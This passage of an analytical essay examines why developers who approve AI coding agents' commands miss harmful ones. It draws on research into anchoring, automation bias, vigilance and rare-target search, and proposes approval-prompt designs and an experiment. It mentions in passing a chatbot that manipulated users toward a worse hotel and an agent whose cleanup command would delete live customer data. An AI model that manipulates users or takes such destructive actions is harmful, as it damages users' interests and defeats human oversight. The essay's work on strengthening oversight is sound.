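Finally, they rated the work again and wrote comments on it. If someone accepted flawed work without noticing the mistake, the researchers counted it as over-reliance.

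Over-reliance was lowest in the assumptions group and highest in the what-if group, a significant difference (p = .008). But neither group differed detectably from the people who just clicked "Proceed", so the experiment doesn't suggest that asking about assumptions is better than asking nothing. Answering both questions brought no detectable improvement either, although participants rated that version the most helpful.

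The paper also reports two analyses that conflict, though it describes them as consistent. In the second, which adjusts for participants' backgrounds and for the tasks, accuracy is 33% in the assumptions group, 52% in the "Proceed" group and 58% in the what-if group, the reverse of the order in the raw results. People also do better on the flawed plans in the adjusted analysis, but worse in the raw results. Perhaps the second analysis counted wrong judgements as right ones, in which case it would support the paper's main conclusion. Until this is resolved, the experiment is weak evidence for asking reviewers any particular question.

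The people asked the what-if question caught the fewest mistakes. This complicates the case for requiring deliberate thinking, because Evans and Stanovich define it partly as working out what would follow if something were different. But interviews with 12 other participants suggest that people often took the question as a request to double-check the plan, so they may not have done much of this hypothetical thinking.

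*AI Watchdog* (2026) reports a more clearly disappointing result for forced reflection. In this experiment, 150 people made choices with the help of a chatbot whose messages included attempts to manipulate them, for instance into booking a more expensive, lower-rated hotel. People went along with 71.7% of these attempts when they had no warning and 53.7% when a warning appeared at the moment of manipulation. When the same warning required a written reply, they went along with 63.0%, which was not significantly different from having no warning.

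The difference between the two kinds of warning could also be due to chance, as each group had only about 30 people, so the experiment doesn't show that a written reply does harm. But the researchers had predicted that it would help, and they found no sign of that. The plain warning worked even though it didn't make people better at pointing out the manipulation. Across the whole experiment, 80% of participants flagged none of the manipulative messages. A reviewer might likewise refuse a bad command because of a warning but be unable to explain what was wrong with it.

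### Three kinds of alternative

A requirement to give reviewers alternatives could mean offering them several actions to choose from, giving them evidence for and against one action, or having them record their own judgement before they see the proposal.

Offering reviewers several actions helps them catch a mistake only if at least one of the actions avoids it. The simulated AI in the meal experiment always offered four ranked replacements. When it had picked the wrong ingredient to replace, all four were replacements for that ingredient, so every option contained the same mistake. An agent could similarly offer three ways to run the cleanup script that all reach the live database. A better rule would require at least one option that changes less, such as deleting only the temporary files.

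It may also be wise not to mark one option as recommended, as Cummings and Guerlain decided after their missile experiment. Neither that experiment nor the meal experiment tested whether a narrower option leads people to approve fewer harmful actions, so the case for requiring one is still mainly practical.

In 2023, the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed "evaluative AI", in which a decision aid helps people weigh the evidence for and against the options they are considering, rather than recommending an answer. This would correct a bias in approval prompts, because an agent usually gives only reasons in favour of its proposal.

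None of these experiments tested Miller's design. The nearest evidence concerns contrastive explanations, which tell people why a system chose one option over a plausible rival. Ghosh and colleagues report that such explanations reduced over-reliance in earlier work. An agent's commands pose a further problem because the agent would probably write both lists. If it fails to detect that the script reaches the live database, the case against will omit this and the prompt will wrongly appear balanced.

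The evidence is better for having people give their own answer before they see the AI's. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments modelled on RisCanvi, a system that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials see its assessment and press one button to confirm it or another to change it, much like an approval prompt. They disagree with it 3.2% of the time, even though only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk reoffend, a figure the system doesn't display.

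In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain judged whether the defendants in three criminal cases were guilty. For each case they read seven testimonies that all supported the same conclusion, and received an incorrect assessment said to come from an AI. Half saw the assessment before giving their own judgement and half saw it afterwards. Across two experiments, the incorrect assessments made people less accurate, particularly when people saw them before judging.

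Agudo and colleagues also describe a 2019 experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, in which people estimated how likely defendants were to miss a court date or be arrested before trial. The most accurate group made an estimate, saw the algorithm's, and then gave a final answer. They did better than people who saw the algorithm's estimate first and people who never saw it.

The usual explanation is anchoring. According to *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), people who see a suggested answer start from it and adjust, but because adjusting takes effort, they tend to stop at the first plausible result. Mitchell and colleagues list anchoring among the biases that impede oversight of agents. Reviewers who answer before seeing the suggestion avoid the anchor, at least in their initial answer. But in the meal experiment, answering first was not detectably better than waiting for the suggestion or clicking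 to see it, so the order may matter less than having some time without the suggestion.

### From advice to permission

In nearly all these experiments, a computer suggests an answer to someone who has to identify an ingredient, judge a defendant or choose a hotel. Ghosh and colleagues came closer to studying approval, because their participants decided whether a plan and draft were ready, but no action followed from the decision. The evidence about actual permissions comes from Zhong and colleagues' reports of damage and Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers. The reports suggest what is wrong with permission prompts, and the experiment measured how often people miss a dangerous command. Neither compares how well people review with different prompts.

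Suggestions probably influence people who review a computer's proposed actions, as they do people who receive its advice. Anchoring doesn't depend on whether the computer proposes an answer or an action, and neither does the tendency to take an explanation as a sign of competence. The influence may even be stronger for permissions, because a developer only has to press a key, while a person who receives advice still has to give an answer.

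Answering first is less certain to help developers review an agent's commands, because the benefit depends on the reviewer being able to answer. The people in the meal experiment could see the food, and without an AI they found the right ingredient about half the time. Those who judged defendants had all the testimonies. A developer who sees only `python3 scripts/cleanup.py` has nothing comparable to work from. Many developers also use an agent because they don't know which command to run, so asking them to write one first would defeat the purpose.

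But a developer can nearly always say what the action should and should not affect, and no computer has better information about that than the person who gave the task. In this respect, the answer-first design may suit permission requests better than it suits advice, though nobody has tested this on approval prompts.

The size of the effects is even less likely to carry over, since it varies widely between kinds of advice. People in the meal experiment chose the AI's wrong ingredient 64% of the time when they saw the suggestion immediately. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, found automation bias in only about 7% of cases, and the advice improved performance overall. These percentages measure different things, and neither is a safe basis for predicting developers' behaviour.

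### The cleanup prompt rewritten

The table gives a version of the cleanup prompt for each design. The times are estimates based on people reading four words a second, taking five seconds to choose between options or weigh up two lists, and 20 seconds to write a short answer. They leave out the time lost to being interrupted, which could well be larger.

| Design | What the developer sees | Time per prompt | Time for 100 prompts |
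| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Effects | "Deletes 214 temporary files and 1,200 customer rows from the live database. No backup found." | 4 seconds | 7 minutes |
| Options | "Delete only the 214 temporary files; delete the files and 1,200 live customer rows (no backup found); or stop." | 10 seconds | 17 minutes |
| For and against | "For: removes the 214 temporary files and uses the project's own script. Against: deletes 1,200 customer rows from the live database, no backup found, and the files can be removed without it." | 13 seconds | 22 minutes |
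| Forced reflection | "What does this step assume about the database?" After a written answer, the effects appear. | 26 seconds | 43 minutes |
| Answer first | "What should this step delete, and what must it leave alone?" After a written answer, the effects appear. | 27 seconds | 45 minutes |

Any of these would probably save the customers' data, but mostly because each mentions the 1,200 rows. Without that fact, the only options would be to run the script or not, and there would be little to say against running it. The reflection question would still help, but only because it reveals that a database is involved. The assumptions question in Ghosh and colleagues' experiment may have helped for a similar reason, since it came with a choice of possible assumptions and so gave people information as well as a prompt to reflect.

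The effects line is therefore the obvious one to require, and it also takes the reviewer the least effort. Producing it could mean running the command on a copy or in a transaction, which takes computing time and isn't possible for some actions, such as sending an e-mail. Where the software can't determine the effects, the prompt should show that they are unknown, which would give the reviewer a reason to open the script or refuse.

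Answering first takes a long time mostly because the developer is asked the question a hundred times. The developer could instead answer it once, at the start of the task, saying for example that the agent may delete the test files but must leave all databases alone. That would take about 23 seconds. Software could then compare each command's effects with the answer and interrupt only when they conflict. Some developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews already do something like this by keeping a list of things the agent must never delete. A written answer would also help with the problem Anthropic found in its classifier, which often identified a danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to.

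Developers might also prefer this arrangement. In a survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents reported in *Hedwig* (2026), 11 wanted the agent to check in at key milestones and another two wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened. The sample is small, and people's preferences are a poor guide to what helps them catch errors. But users are likely to switch off a design they find tiresome, as users in 80 of Zhong and colleagues' reports had done with ordinary prompts.

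Nobody knows how long any of these designs would keep working. Participants judged only three cases in Agudo and colleagues' first experiment, five pieces of writing in Ghosh and colleagues' and 24 scored meals in Buçinca and colleagues'. A developer who is asked the same question a hundred times a day may soon type "test files only" without reading what follows. An employer could test this by showing half of its developers the effects line alone and the other half the same line with a question, planting the same few harmful commands in both groups' work, and comparing catch rates in the first and tenth weeks.

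## Do reviewers miss errors because they think too little?

How long a better prompt keeps working depends on why reviewers miss errors. Suppose the prompt states that the cleanup will delete 1,200 customer rows from the live database, and a developer approves it anyway. The developer may have thought too little about it or been focused on something else. Harmful requests may be so rare that the developer no longer expects one. Or the developer may have sensibly decided that careful reading takes more time than it saves. A question that forces reflection might help someone who thinks too little, but someone who considers careful reading a waste of time will answer it briefly and carry on.

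### The feeling of rightness

Sharkey blames missed errors on shallow thinking, as do Mitchell and colleagues. Valerie Thompson, who designed the two-answer experiments, has proposed that people stop thinking when they do because an answer that comes to mind easily feels right, and that the stronger this feeling is, the less they reconsider.

In *Response generation, not response execution, influences feelings of rightness in reasoning*, Stewart, Risko and Fugelsang (2023) ran two experiments in which 40 students each judged whether the conclusions of 48 short arguments followed from their premises. For each argument, the students answered quickly, rated on a seven-point scale how likely that answer was to be right, and then answered again with no time limit. They tended to spend less time rethinking answers they had rated more likely to be right. The correlation between a student's ratings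 and rethinking times averaged −0.44 in the first experiment and −0.42 in the second. In the first experiment, the answers students later changed had an average rating of 3.9, compared with 5.4 for those they kept.

The researchers also wanted to know whether a slow response makes an answer feel less right. On half of the problems they slowed the mouse pointer, which added about three seconds to the first answer. This had no detectable effect on the feeling of rightness or on rethinking time. A countdown on an approve button might be no more effective. (The students could see that the slow mouse had nothing to do with the problem, and may have ignored it for that reason.)

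But rethinking didn't help the students much. They spent an average of 12 or 13 seconds on it, and their accuracy rose from about 60% to about 63%. The feeling of rightness seems to be a better explanation of when people stop thinking than of why they make mistakes.

If reviewers miss errors mainly because they think too little, they should approve a harmful command more often when the agent's reason for it reads smoothly than when the same reason is worded clumsily. Distraction, the rarity of errors and the effort of reading wouldn't obviously produce this difference.

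### Following a chatbot's wrong answers

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) provides more direct evidence about AI, from three experiments with 1,372 people in all. Participants answered seven questions like the bat-and-ball problem, and most could ask a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o for help. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the correct answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others. It added a short explanation to each answer.

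In the first experiment, 121 people worked without a chatbot and 238 could consult one, which they did on slightly more than half of the questions. When they consulted it, they followed its correct answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time.

| | Questions answered correctly |
| --- | --- |
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and correct | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

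People with the chatbot also rated their confidence higher, at 77% on average compared with 65% for those without it, though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning that someone adopts the AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of using intuition or deliberation.

The 79.8% figure overstates how far the chatbot misled people, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of unaided, and participants without a chatbot got more than half of the questions wrong. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% measures the damage better, although it includes questions on which people never opened the chatbot. Following a wrong answer also doesn't prove that someone skipped the thinking, since they may have checked the answer and missed the mistake.

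In the second experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per question lowered unaided accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%, but people followed the chatbot's wrong answers about as often with the limit (72.3%) as without it (74.6%). In the last experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they received, compared with 20.0% for participants who got neither money nor feedback. Across all three experiments, people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong adopted its answer 73.2% of the time.

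Many people could evidently find the mistake when they had a reason to look for it. This is consistent with shallow thinking, but equally consistent with sensibly saving effort. Shaw and Nave write that surrender is "not inherently irrational" where the system is better than the person. The same participants received both the money and the feedback, so we can't tell from the experiment which of the two made the difference.

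### Attention that goes elsewhere

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* attributes complacency to where people direct their attention. People monitor an automatic system less closely when they also have manual work to do. The review concludes that simple practice doesn't fix this. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and two colleagues, people who had to fly a simulated aircraft missed many failures of an automatic engine monitor, while people with nothing else to do caught nearly all of them. A developer who writes one feature while an agent works on another is in a similar position to the people who were flying.

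Attention also fades during long periods of watching. Psychologists have studied this decline in vigilance since the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. But *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in such experiments are brief, whereas an X-ray image stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. An approval prompt also stays on the screen, so a developer whose mind wanders for ten seconds won't miss it, though they may answer it while thinking about something else.

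Anthropic's testers each met only one planted dangerous command, and those who met it late in a session caught it less often than those who met it early. Their attention may have tired, or they may have come to expect every prompt to be safe, since a tester who met the command after 50 other prompts had seen 50 harmless prompts in a row.

*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate these two causes. The researchers had 60 people search 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for some participants and in 50% for the others. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked participants whether they had just been thinking about the search or about something else. People missed the T more often when it was rare, and also when their minds had wandered. Once the researchers accounted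 for mind wandering, the rarity of the T added little to most of their predictions.

The researchers conclude that mind wandering causes much of the rarity effect but not all of it. Their analyses don't agree well enough to settle the matter. For displays that contained a T, one analysis found that rarity increased both mind wandering and misses. But the model that best fitted those displays included no effect of rarity, even on mind wandering, so it can't explain why people missed more rare targets. The researchers also observed mind wandering without manipulating it, and people who find a search difficult may be more likely to drift off.

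If inattention is the problem, a developer who misses a bad prompt while coding should catch the same prompt when they have nothing to do but review. They should also catch more bad prompts after a break, even if bad prompts are no more common then.

### Rare targets

Research on rarity began with baggage screeners and radiologists, who look for things that are almost never there. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts the original laboratory experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, Wolfe describes a later experiment in which volunteers searched X-ray images of luggage for guns and knives. *The ultra-rare-item effect*, by Mitroff and Biggs, examines the rarest targets, using millions of searches from a luggage-screening game. The Association for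 Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports the players' results.

| Search | Missed when common | Missed when rare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First laboratory experiment | 7% (target in 50% of displays) | 30% (1%) |
| Volunteers and luggage X-rays | 20% (50%) | 40% (2%) |
| Radiologists and mammograms | 12% (50%) | 30% (about 1%) |
| Luggage-screening game | 8% (more than 1%) | 73% (less than 0.15%) |

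In the game, the rare and common items were different objects, so some of that gap may reflect how hard each was to spot. The mammogram study avoids this problem. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 specialists over nine months. Later, six of the specialists read all 100 in one session of about three hours. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six readers in the later session. The two settings differed in other ways, but doctors would presumably try at least as hard when they believed the patients were real.

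Researchers describe such results with two quantities. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell targets from everything else, and the criterion is how much evidence the person needs before reporting one. If H is the share of targets that someone reports, F is the share of harmless cases they wrongly report, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, then

sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

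criterion = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

When cancer was common, the specialists reported it in 88% of the cases with cancer and 27% of the healthy cases, which gives a sensitivity of 1.79 and a criterion of −0.28. In the clinic, they reported it in 70% of the cases with cancer and 20% of the healthy cases, which gives a sensitivity of 1.37 and a criterion of 0.16. They needed more evidence to report cancer in the clinic, and they seem to have been worse at distinguishing cancers from healthy cases.

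*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion (how much evidence they needed before reporting a target) was 1.8 standard deviations higher, but their sensitivity did not change detectably. Smaller studies reported bigger shifts, so the true average may be lower. A developer with a raised criterion might read that the command will delete 1,200 customer rows, briefly wonder about it, and decide that the rows must be test data.

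Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift in experiments where people learned after each answer whether they were right. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Developers who use coding agents get similar feedback all day, because one approved command after another finishes without visible trouble.

People's tendency to miss rare targets is hard to remove. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and his colleagues tried several remedies, including forcing people to answer more slowly and having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more of the rare targets, but these bursts also led to more false alarms.

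Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, got a similar benefit by adding extra targets to the search and pointing each one out afterwards. Their results suggest this works because people come to believe targets are more common. But when participants had to look for both a T and an O, the extra targets mainly helped with whichever letter appeared more often among them. By analogy, planting destructive database commands among a developer's prompts might help the developer notice those commands, but not a command that uploads a password.

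*Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) reports more encouraging results. People answered faster when targets were rare, and many of their misses were hasty responses that they could correct if given the chance. An undo button might therefore let the developer reverse some approvals they regret a second later.

The rarity explanation implies that if similar bad prompts turned up more often, a reviewer would be more likely to catch a given one, but would also refuse more harmless prompts. It applies only to errors the reviewer could have seen, because the targets people missed in these experiments were in the image. A developer who sees only `python3 scripts/cleanup.py` misses the customers' rows because the prompt doesn't show them, however common such prompts are.

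### When a glance is the sensible choice

Wolfe compares searching for rare things to looking for lions. It makes sense to look all day on safari in Kenya, but someone who barely looks in a Minneapolis park isn't being careless. Evans and colleagues likewise call this response to rarity "probably adaptive" in most circumstances.

A calculation with invented figures shows how this applies to approval prompts. Suppose one bad approval costs 200 hours of work, careful reading catches 80% of bad prompts, a glance catches none, and one prompt in 5,000 is bad. The time that careful reading saves, on average, is

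(chance that the prompt is bad) × (chance of catching it) × (cost of the harm)

which is 1/5,000 × 0.8 × 720,000 seconds, or about 115 seconds per prompt. Reading is worthwhile if it takes less time than that. If only one prompt in 50,000 is bad, the limit falls to about 12 seconds. If a glance already catches 14% of bad prompts, roughly the rate among Anthropic's testers, then careful reading adds only 66 percentage points, and the limit at one in 5,000 is about 95 seconds.

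By this calculation, a developer who takes five minutes to trace the cleanup script through its settings file is wasting time unless at least one such prompt in 1,920 is bad. A line stating the script's effects takes four seconds to read. If reading it also catches 80% of bad prompts, it is worth reading even when only one in 144,000 is bad. So a quicker check can make careful review sensible without changing the reviewer's attitude.

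The result also depends on who bears the harm. Suppose the developer would lose ten of the 200 hours, and the employer and its customers would lose the rest. At one in 5,000, reading a prompt is then worth less than six seconds if only the developer's loss counts, but 115 seconds if everyone's does. A developer can therefore reasonably glance and approve out of self-interest, even though this is bad for everyone else. More reflection wouldn't change that, because a self-interested developer who thought it through would reach the same answer.

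Rewards do change how people search, as this explanation requires. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people missed fewer rare targets when those targets earned them more, though a target's frequency still had the stronger effect. Participants whom Shaw and Nave paid and gave feedback also rejected more wrong answers. But Wolfe writes that people have "surprisingly little voluntary control" over the effect of rarity, and can't overcome it by telling themselves that the search is important. The adjustment may have served people well on average without anyone choosing it for a particular prompt. Developers also rarely know how many of their prompts are bad, so they can only do this calculation by feel.

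If reviewers miss errors because they are saving effort, they should catch more when a mistake would have worse consequences for them personally, even if the prompts, their workload and the share of bad commands stay the same.

### Can a practised glance count as review?

A glance takes almost no effort, so it would be the ideal review if it were reliable. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked when people can trust an expert's intuition. They had approached intuition from opposing sides, Kahneman by studying errors of judgement and Klein by studying firefighters who sensed that a building was about to collapse. They agreed that intuition is a form of recognition, and that two conditions make it trustworthy. The surroundings must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and the person must have had the chance to learn those cues through long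 practice with prompt, clear feedback. They also agreed that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold.

Approval prompts only partly meet the condition of regularity, because some dangerous commands, such as `make clean && make`, lack a familiar cue. The agents also change, so a developer who has learned where one model tends to go wrong may have to start again with its successor a few months later.

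Feedback is the bigger problem. A developer who refuses a command usually never learns whether it would have done any harm. If they approve it, they may find out weeks later, when a customer complains, or not at all. Grigorev got quick and unmistakable feedback, but only by losing his live database. Bad prompts are also too rare to learn from. If a developer sees 200 prompts a day and one in 5,000 is bad, they would meet a bad one about every 25 working days, and would probably not recognise most of them.

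Expertise might not be enough either. The specialists in the mammogram study had five to 30 years of experience and still missed more than twice as many cancers when cancer was rare. In the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined, professionals and novices did not differ detectably in how far rarity shifted their criterion.

These findings are also in some tension with Kahneman and Klein's second condition. Prompt feedback builds skill, but on a stream of harmless cases it also makes people readier to assume that the next one is harmless. Practising on a set with many bad examples would probably avoid this problem. A developer could learn more about dangerous database commands from an afternoon with 100 prompts, half of them harmful, than from a year of ordinary approvals. Given how the radiologists fared, it is uncertain whether the skill would last through a month in which nothing went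 wrong.

Most people who approve agents' actions therefore don't fully meet either condition, and few get useful feedback. A practised reviewer's quick refusal may still be excellent evidence of danger, but a quick approval is much weaker evidence of safety unless any danger would be obvious from the command itself.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

The four explanations are hard to tell apart in ordinary work because a tired reviewer is usually also reading fluent text, expecting no harm and eager to finish. An experiment could vary these factors separately. Suppose 320 developers each review 200 prompts that state their effects in full, so nobody can fail for lack of information. Near the end, they all see the same harmful command, and researchers compare how many refuse it in each condition.

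| Explanation | What the researchers vary | Result that would support it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shallow thinking | The agent gives its reasons in smooth or clumsy wording, with the same facts | More developers refuse after clumsy wording |
| Attention | Developers only review, with breaks, or review while writing code | More refuse when they only review |
| Rarity | One prompt in 20 is harmful and each miss costs $5, or one in 200 is harmful and a miss costs $50 | More refuse when harmful prompts are common |
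| Economy | Those penalties apply in full, or at a tenth of the amount | More refuse when the penalties are larger |

The rarity comparison includes penalties because economy of effort would also lead people to read less when harm is rare. Approving everything costs an average of 25 cents per prompt in both groups ($5 divided by 20, or $50 divided by 200). Developers who are told these figures and weigh them up should take equal care in both groups. If they still catch a smaller share of harmful prompts when such prompts are rare, the cause is something other than a sensible economy of effort.

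Each developer would be randomly assigned to one version of each condition, so every comparison would include all 320 developers, with about 160 on each side. That would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 30% to 45%. Several of the explanations could be right, and testing how they combine would take many more people.

The researchers should also count how often developers refuse harmless prompts, because inattention and rarity should affect that count differently. In the study by Dewis and colleagues, participants whose minds wandered missed more targets and also reported more that weren't there. A reviewer who has only stopped expecting trouble because it is rare should miss more harmful commands but refuse fewer harmless ones.
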